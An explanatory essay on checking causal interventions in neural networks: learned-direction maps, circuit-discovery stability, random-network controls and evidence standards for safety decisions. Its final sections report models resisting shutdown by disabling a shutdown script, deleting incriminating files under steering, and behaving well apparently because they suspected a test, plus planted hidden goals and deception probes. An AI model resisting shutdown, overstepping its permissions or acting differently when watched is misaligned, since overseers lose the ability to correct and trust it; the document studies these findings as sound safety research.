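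In the two-number example, the patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on an ordinary prompt. Such departures are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found them with DAS and two other popular methods. One reason is that patching can combine coordinates that never occur together. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

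Some departures from natural activations are harmless, for example if later layers respond only to the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size. Others make the network compute its answer in a way it otherwise never would. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. They added the average difference between the activations for A and B to the activations for two B inputs. The intervention succeeded in changing both to A, but for one of them the only active unit was one that no natural input activates.

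Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced these departures without lowering the IIA. In tests on artificial data, training only to minimise this distance reduced the departures from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, and the IIA was above 99 per cent either way. The resulting directions also worked better on classes outside the training data. They caution that a smaller departure makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

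### When the map can do the task itself

DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that the network represents the variable along straight directions. There is good evidence that networks represent some things in more complicated ways, so a researcher may want a more flexible map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. The map must be reversible, so that the researcher can swap a variable and then return to ordinary activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

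- The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and return an activation that leads to the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to turn activations into outputs.

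The theorem does not show that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on held-out data. For a small network with random weights and a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, the best map achieved an IIA of over 80 per cent. For the task with two names, maps achieved near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

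High accuracy on held-out data does not show that the network implements the algorithm, because the map itself may have learned to do the task. The map and the layers above it form a new, trained system, and held-out accuracy measures how well that whole system generalises.

A stricter split between training and test data helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, so it had not learned a fully general rule. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this. But a strict split isn't enough by itself, because the disputed direction in GPT-2 Small worked with new names and a new template.

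A simpler map can do less of the task itself. A rotation can select a weighted sum of the activations, but it can't compute a complicated function of them. If it succeeds, the information must already vary along a direction that later layers can respond to, either directly or through the kind of mixture that Makelov and colleagues found. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, linear maps improved at roughly the same pace as the model. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training.

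Simple maps also gave more informative comparisons between layers. In the equality task, the IIA of linear maps fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the variables were easier to manipulate in earlier layers. With a flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared.

However, a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses but represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. They find it plausible that linear maps describe the Pythia model better, but say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

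### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even linear maps can be too flexible. A rotation uses the same direction to read the difference between donor and recipient and to write the change. A general linear map can read one direction, r, and write another, w:

patched vector = recipient + (r · donor − r · recipient) × w, where r · w = 1

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. The recipient is (−1, −3) and the donor is (1, −3), so both lead to "is". Patching along the diagonal gives (0, −2), which is still singular. But if the patch reads with r = (1, 0.2) and writes along w = (0, 5), the result is (−1, 7) and the verb becomes "are", so the subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural.

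In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) produced this absurd result in Pythia-1b. They used a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates, and it worked on held-out sentences. They call such a combination a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant direction in the earlier example, the direction for verb number is active in ordinary plural sentences, so the patched activation may look natural and a test for unnatural activations could miss the problem.

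English verbs clearly don't agree with gender, but other cases are less obvious. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries into the tens column. The MIB benchmark proposed that Llama-3.1-8B might represent this carry as a separate variable. If so, patching that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but the slightly more general map did, with its best result at layer 20.

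To find out why, the researchers set the two coordinates to many different values and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, so the map had only combined two separate directions. For subject-verb number agreement, a feature that Pythia-1b does use, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

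Removing both coordinates from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The learned pair may therefore matter slightly, and later components may have compensated for its loss. It is more telling that the same carry signal could change the answer by amounts other than 10. If a map can make a carry add any number, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries tens in this way. The model may still represent the carry in some other form.

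Some researchers already guard against these problems. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) restricts DAS to a linear subspace and reports only how far the result exceeds random subspaces and a baseline for effects that need no real mechanism. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to related cases. But random subspaces are easy to outperform, as random vectors were in Li and Li's experiment. A stricter test is to compare the result with a search for a false algorithm that uses the same map and the same amount of training.

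### Checks to run, in order

1. Before training, fix the algorithm, the candidate sites, the size of the subspace and the type of map. Start with a rotation in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because every earlier update to that token position has to pass through it.

2. Include pairs of prompts for which the algorithm predicts an answer different from the donor's. Keep the test names, facts and templates out of training. Report the IIA next to the network's own accuracy, along with the changes in the logits.

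3. Repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, and for an algorithm that the trained network certainly does not use. If either search works about as well, the IIA is not evidence for the hypothesis, and the later checks can't rescue it.

4. Patch the whole component. If only the learned direction has an effect, do not conclude that the component normally supplies the variable. If a single matrix reads the component, also patch the direction's connected part, rescaled to length 1. A large drop is a reason for suspicion, but the reply by Wu and colleagues shows why it is not a verdict.

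5. Compare the patched activations with natural ones that have the same value of the variable. For a subspace of one or two dimensions, also map which values produce which answers, and check that ordinary prompts lie in the regions for their own answers.

6. Identify the components that write to the direction and those that read from it. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that supply the position signal write to the residual-stream direction, while the feedforward block does not write that signal on ordinary prompts.

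7. Remove the direction during ordinary runs, and compare the damage with that from removing other directions trained in the same way. Test both the task that should need the variable and tasks that should not. If nothing changes, check whether later components have compensated before concluding that the network does not use it.

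## How to check that a circuit is not fitted to one setting

Circuits can be overfitted in the same way as learned directions. A circuit search goes through thousands of connections between a network's components and keeps the ones that seem to matter for a task. The usual evidence for the result is its faithfulness: the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains. If the measure is the logit difference,

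faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

A circuit that scores 90 per cent with one set of prompts, one type of ablation and one metric may score much worse when any of these changes, and the search may also return a different circuit.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits with small changes to the method. One was a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the task with John and Mary, called indirect object identification. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent, which they measured by replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

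Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. They ablated single connections instead of whole components, took replacement activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or ablated every token position instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0, which means that the circuit alone ranked the wrong name above the right one, to above 100 per cent.

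Their second example is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's components with averages, it was right about 33 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit was right 0 per cent of the time, because the replacement activations brought in the other athlete's sport. This does not refute the original study, which was looking for where the model recalls the sport, not for a complete circuit.

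A tiny transformer with a known program shows why no single ablation is correct. The program calculates the proportion of letters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zeroing that connection destroys the position, so the circuit has to include the connection. Patching it from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the circuit can leave it out. Miller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the ablation that fits their question. Zeroing is suitable if they want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 Small produce a name at all. If they only want to know how the model chooses between John and Mary, they can use averages over similar sentences instead.

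If a claim is about particular connections, the test should keep only those connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised the accuracy of one set of connections in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points, so most of its apparent success came from connections the search had not selected.

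### New prompts and new settings

The same search method can return different circuits for different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for three simple tasks in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. In one test, they drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

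| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit's answer differs from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Sample drawn from the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their connections. The table does not show that paraphrasing matters less than resampling, because the paraphrasing test covered only two of the three tasks, and a sample drawn with repeats contains less information, since it leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

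Much of the instability probably comes from connections near the cutoff. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. For the gradient-based estimates that fast searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of about 10 per cent. An error of that size would rarely remove a strong connection, but it could easily change which of many weak ones are kept.

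Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated searches for circuits on prompts with rarer or more common words. Of the connections that the search selected for every kind of prompt, 57 to 82 per cent also appeared in all three repeats, compared with about 1 per cent of those it selected for only one kind. A researcher can therefore repeat the search and keep the connections that most runs select.

Averaging over prompts with different wording can also hide differences between their circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group barely overlapped with those from the other. A circuit based on the average would mix the two and might describe neither. The search should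 therefore run separately on each template, and the final test should include templates that the search never used.

Changing the settings can have an even larger effect. For a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a range of years, two versions of the same search found circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits gave the full model's answer about 80 per cent of the time, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.071 for the task with two names, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

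*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses part of the problem by proposing a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if only a limited number of examples change. The guarantee would not cover a change of ablation or metric.

### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied all these choices together for GPT-2 Small and the task with two names. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before the main run. The options all came from published software and covered the method of scoring connections, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations.

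In 8,279 of these cases, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 circuits from the remaining cases into a short statement, such as "late layers, sparse", modelled on the documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. Early layers appeared in 47.9 per cent of the statements, late layers in 43.6 per cent and middle layers in 8.5 per cent. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent. Standardising the metric reduced the share of pairs with different statements to 59.4 per cent, while standardising any other single choice left it above 70 per cent.

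Much of the disagreement in these figures comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap of more than 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of it. Even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one, the sizes that Mahale reports would give a median overlap of only 5 per cent. The observed 4 per cent is therefore almost no evidence that the searches found different parts of the network.

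Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. Mahale's counts imply this breakdown:

| Connections in the circuit | Circuits | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 2,000 | 4,869 | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Random sets of 5,000 or more connections also always produce a single statement, because they touch every component in the model. The second row may therefore reflect the rule that assigns a circuit to a group of layers more than it reflects GPT-2 Small. Most of the smaller circuits are assigned to late layers. This may be due to the task, or the searches may favour connections close to the output because those connections affect the logits most directly.

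Some disagreement remains even among circuits of equal size. The named layers differ in 27.1 per cent of pairs and the full statements in 27.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits. But the largest circuits lower both averages because they all lead to the same statement. Without them, the full statements differ in about 45 per cent of pairs, compared with 70 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore give more consistent results than random selection, but two analysts who agreed on the size of the circuit would still often describe it differently.

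The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. At 500 to 2,000 connections, the discovered circuits disagree in 43 to 57 per cent of pairs, and the random ones in at most 14 per cent. Random sets this large are spread so evenly that they nearly always lead to the same statement, so their stability is not evidence of accuracy.

Mahale planned to use four metrics equally, but the threshold rejected 0.3 per cent of the combinations for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, and 78 per cent of those for sufficiency. As a result, 52 per cent of the circuits came from comprehensiveness, and a different threshold rule could change the 73.2 per cent figure. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Its best-supported conclusion is that researchers who report a circuit should say how they chose its size and whether the stated location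 changes at other sizes.

### Whether different circuits can be the same mechanism

A search can find different circuits even when the model has only one mechanism. If the model can send the same information along several routes, a search for a small circuit has to leave some of them out, and a slight change in the prompts may change which ones remain.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in five Pythia models to test whether a circuit is fitted to one setting. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should produce D. They searched for circuits using prompts with four groups of words, from rare to common, and with a mixture of all four. Three repeats for each model and type of prompt gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap between two circuits for the same type of prompt was 0.39, barely more than the 0.37 between circuits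 for different types.

They then started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five types of prompt, and added those that the search had selected for only one type. If the connections selected for rare words, for example, did something specific to rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own type of prompt and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

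The test can also detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and connections the search selected for one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control is reassuring, but the two rules differ far more than two ways of copying a word would.

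Two of their other results are weaker evidence. When they copied final-position vectors between prompts with rare and common words, the four larger models gave the donor prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time. But they report only the best layer for each model. In Pythia-410M that was layer 23 of 24, where a patch would transfer the answer whatever mechanism had produced it.

They also found that pairs of circuits in these models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts about whether the answer was right. The circuits were right on 88 to 96 per cent of prompts on average. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on

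0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

of prompts. For accuracies from 88 to 96 per cent, the same calculation gives 79 to 92 per cent, almost exactly the observed range.

Mahale corrected for this kind of chance agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two circuits are right and wrong on the same prompts, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict given their accuracies. The circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the two circuits are not interchangeable, and so cannot be different descriptions of one mechanism.

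A low kappa between two circuits' mistakes does not prove that the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only 51 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between two names. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that GPT-2 Small itself is nearly perfect on this task. Circuits that guess will not make the same mistakes, even if each contains a fragment of the same mechanism. The largest circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, and their rare mistakes may depend on what the ablation disrupted. Kappa also requires both circuits to answer the same prompts. The random seed in this study changed the sample of prompts, so comparing circuits across seeds would give a kappa near zero unless they all also answered a common set.

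The evidence for a shared mechanism in the copying task is therefore good when only the prompts change. It is still unclear whether the circuits found in GPT-2 Small under different analysis settings share a mechanism. A better test would use only circuits that do the task well, exchange their connections as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, and check whether the circuits fail on the same altered prompts.

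If several sets of connections work equally well, a researcher can't present one of them as the place where the model does the task, even if they all share a mechanism. A circuit can also work less well on prompts unlike those used to find it. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found using prompts with rarer words were right on 92 per cent of prompts with more common words, but circuits found using the more common words were right on only 72 per cent of prompts with the rarer ones.

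### What averages hide

A component can matter on every prompt and still have an average effect of zero. For example, an attention head might add 2 to the right answer's lead on half the prompts and subtract 2 on the other half. A search that ranks components by their average effect would discard it. Averaging can also make an unfaithful circuit look faithful. A circuit that scores 150 per cent on half the prompts and 50 per cent on the rest has an average faithfulness of 100 per cent, the same as a circuit that matches the full model on every prompt.

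The published circuit for the task with two names has some of this problem. Miller and colleagues found that its scores on the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The order of the calculation matters too, as this invented example shows:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
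|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 137.5% |

The circuit misses by more on prompt 1, but prompt 2 gets the more extreme score because the full model's logit difference is so small. Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme scores on single prompts arise this way and do not mean the circuit has failed. A scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the full model's, with one point per prompt, avoids dividing by a small number. It also shows on which prompts the circuit ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the full model.

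Steering experiments need the same breakdown by input, and another by model. If a steering method raises refusals by 60 percentage points in one model and does nothing in two others, the average gain of 20 points does not match the result in any of them. Xun's one clear success and the small advantages in Li and Li's comparison also failed to carry over to other models.

Pooling results from several models can create a pattern that no single model has. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the size of each circuit, as a share of the network, with the share of its connections that appeared for every type of prompt. The correlation was 0.96 across all five models, but the correlations within individual models averaged only 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the models in both measures.

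### The same analysis on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of voxels they tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues use the salmon as an analogy for any system that cannot contain the mechanism an analysis is looking for. If the analysis finds the mechanism there anyway, finding it in another system is only weak evidence that it exists.

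For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a copy with the same architecture and random weights. A researcher can test a circuit against such copies as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, ablation, metric, search method and circuit size.
2. Run the search on the trained network and record the circuit's score on held-out prompts.
3. Give the network new random weights and repeat the entire search. Testing the old circuit in the random network is not enough, because the search needs the same chance to fit each network.
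4. Repeat step 3 at least 20 times and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. Random networks need no training, so most of the compute goes to repeating the search.

An untrained network's output barely depends on the prompt, so a nearly empty circuit can reproduce it almost perfectly. Untrained networks would therefore score well on a measure that only compares the circuit's output with the full network's. A better score is the circuit's difference in output between two prompts divided by the full network's difference, with each averaged over prompts before dividing.

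The test catches some serious errors. Patching the last residual-stream vector fails because it scores 1 in every random network, which gives p = 21/21 = 1. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used to find an algorithm in untrained models would also fail. Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes in BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 20 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers.

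The test is still easy to pass, as Méloux and colleagues stress. A random network cannot do the task, so almost any analysis that detects some effect of training can pass, even if it describes the mechanism wrongly. Several circuits in the same trained network may also pass, so the test does not distinguish between them. Using random circuits from the trained network as a control has the same limitation. In the copying study, all 75 circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, although many of the 75 had little in common.

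More demanding comparisons change less of the network. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Comparing with a checkpoint from before the model could do the task tests whether the circuit appeared along with the ability. The hardest test uses a network whose mechanism is already known, such as the tiny transformer that counts letters or the models with two rules, so a researcher can check whether the search finds the right components and whether it would also accept wrong ones.

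## What to require before a safety decision rests on an intervention

A company might cite a steering experiment as a reason to release a model, or describe a circuit in documents for a regulator. The people judging this evidence usually did not run the experiment, so they need to know what to ask for. Some researchers have proposed standards for causal claims about networks, while others argue that many safety uses need no explanation of the mechanism.

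### Naming the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state their identification assumptions, as economists do. These are the conditions that must hold for the data to support a causal claim. For example, an economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to say why it is fair to compare participants with everyone else, such as that a lottery decided who took part.

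Lin and Liu list three such assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not switch on a dormant route, and the metric reflects the property of interest. A high patch score does not show that any of them holds. For example, patching the disputed direction in GPT-2 Small's feedforward block had a large effect even though the patch probably switched on a dormant route.

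Their protocol asks researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what follows if the key assumptions fail.

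In the tic-tac-toe study, Nagar and Tan would have had to state their untested assumption that late attention does not simply copy a move chosen earlier. Readers could then have noticed the gap without knowing the last-layer algebra.

Lin and Liu looked for a section on identification assumptions in ten papers and found none, although six papers discussed some assumptions. Two coders then found no such section in 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text contains one. The larger audit therefore adds little to the smaller one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also make coders disagree.

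Researchers could satisfy the protocol by copying a standard paragraph from paper to paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. For a safety decision, a reviewer should insist on at least one completed test that could have counted against the claim. The protocol itself would accept a description of evidence against the claim, even if nobody had looked for that evidence.

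### Matching the claim to the experiment

Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Question about refusal | Typical evidence | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Probes | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
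| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Patching, ablation, steering | "affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have caused a refusal? | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, classified the claims under human oversight. In 53.5 per cent of cases, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. This share averaged 64 per cent in papers on circuits and 35 per cent in applied work. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

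The percentage depends on the coding, and falls to 47.0 if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as strong claims. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a range of 47 to 54 per cent, but even this looks too narrow, because rerunning the same language model with a fixed prompt gave 41.9 per cent. Agreement among seven models about the wording was only moderate, slightly below the level the researchers had set in advance. The study also counted "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that it measures how readers could misunderstand a claim, not how many findings are wrong.

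Some claims on the top rung are much harder to establish than others. A researcher can test whether a particular change would have caused a refusal on one prompt by rerunning the prompt with that change and the same random seed. It is much harder to show that a component is necessary in general, or that no other circuit does the same job.

A claim can also match its evidence perfectly and still be uninformative. An intervention can directly support the claim that "patching the last residual-stream vector changes the answer", but that claim is true of every network. Hu and colleagues address this by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. To establish a role, they would have researchers state what operation the component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

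In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds' singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, so its immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Self-repair similarly distorts the results of ablations in neural networks.

### Requiring analysts to agree

Mahale starts from what a regulator needs. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to an explanation. Mahale considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence, although the quoted passages do not mention circuits.

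If a provider files a circuit, a second competent analyst with the same system and tools should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale turns this into a criterion:

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

The provider lists the analysis choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes a fixed program that turns every result into a statement. With 200 analyses and a tolerance of 5 per cent, at least 190 must give the same statement. For Mahale's circuits, agreement was only 41.1 per cent. Even for the simplest statement to an affected person, which had only two possible versions, agreement was 72.9 per cent, below the 80 per cent that the loosest tolerance requires.

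That loosest tolerance is very generous. If 80 per cent of analyses give one statement and the rest all give another, two analysts who each pick an analysis at random will agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

With a 95 to 5 split, the probability is about 0.91.

Analyses that find nothing should also count towards the total. Otherwise a provider could pass by choosing a rule that discards most of the analyses that disagree. Mahale left out the combinations that produced no circuit, and including them lowers the most common statement's share to 19.6 per cent. A provider could also pad the list with near-identical analyses, so someone other than the provider should be able to add to it.

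Agreement does not guarantee that a claim is true. Mahale's largest random circuits would meet the criterion at any tolerance, and a claim that the last layer has the largest effect in a final-position sweep would meet it almost as easily. The criterion helps reject unstable evidence, but a claim that meets it still needs a test that could show it to be false.

### When performance is enough

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, presents the opposing view. The team has given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because self-repair makes causal experiments hard to interpret. It now starts from a safety goal, finds a measurable proxy task for it, and tries the simplest methods first. On this view, a steering vector or probe needs to work on cases that were not used to build it, but researchers do not have to know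 how it works.

Sometimes the simplest method involves no internal intervention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was a good test of the explanation for Gemini, but the organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

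Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Performance on held-out data is enough when the decision depends only on that performance and the test resembles the intended use. A company that wants a probe to select conversations for human review needs to know how many deceptive answers the probe catches and how many honest ones it flags, but not what the probe's direction means.

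The test must reflect how common deception is in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. If half the test answers are deceptive, about 98 per cent of its flags are correct. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in real use, then among 100,000 answers the probe flags 90 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones, so about 4 per cent of its flags are correct.

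The same standard suits a steering vector that makes a product more polite or less repetitive. Users will notice if the vector stops working, a failure does little harm, and the company can retest it whenever the model changes.

Held-out performance is not enough if people will try to get around the safeguard, or if the model may detect tests and behave differently in them. It is also weak evidence that a dangerous trait is absent. If a probe catches all 300 deceptive answers in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent cases without a miss, and the result would apply only to the kind of deception tested.

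An alternative is to plant the trait. Google DeepMind praises an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. This shows whether a method can detect a trait that is there. But the investigators had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of them could succeed with little more than a sophisticated text search. Investigators are unlikely to have such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

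### Steering against evaluation awareness

Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). The card describes a test with 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80 per cent of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on that suspicion.

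Anthropic steered against 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into components that people can try to label. One was labeled "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. Anthropic subtracted each vector at every token position and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting files.

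| Test | No steering | Steering against one vector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | 0% | Mostly 0 to 5%, at most 8 to 9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the tempting scenarios. Ten random features had a smaller effect on these remarks and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the tempting scenarios.

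Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that the steering reveals a misalignment rate of roughly 8 per cent. That figure is the highest of 14, at strengths that Anthropic adjusted to make the effects as large as possible without seriously degrading the output, so the experiment does not measure such a rate. Testing on held-out scenarios would have corrected for luck in that search.

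The random features make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have caused the same misbehaviour. However, Anthropic matched the random features' length only to the other autoencoder features, not to the four vectors from prompt pairs. According to Google DeepMind, one of those four worked best, so the most effective vector had no control of equal length.

A vector might also combine awareness of tests with something about ethics, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to concern good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out. In one case, the steered model deleted the files without discussing the ethics, and Anthropic suggests that the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

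The financial crime scenarios provide some evidence that the vector does not promote misconduct in general. The model mentioned tests in only 10 per cent of them, and steering never led to misconduct, though the scenarios may have been less tempting. A better test would use scenarios in which an older model often misbehaves and the new one shows no sign of suspicion. If steering still increased misconduct there, the vector would probably be doing more than removing suspicion.

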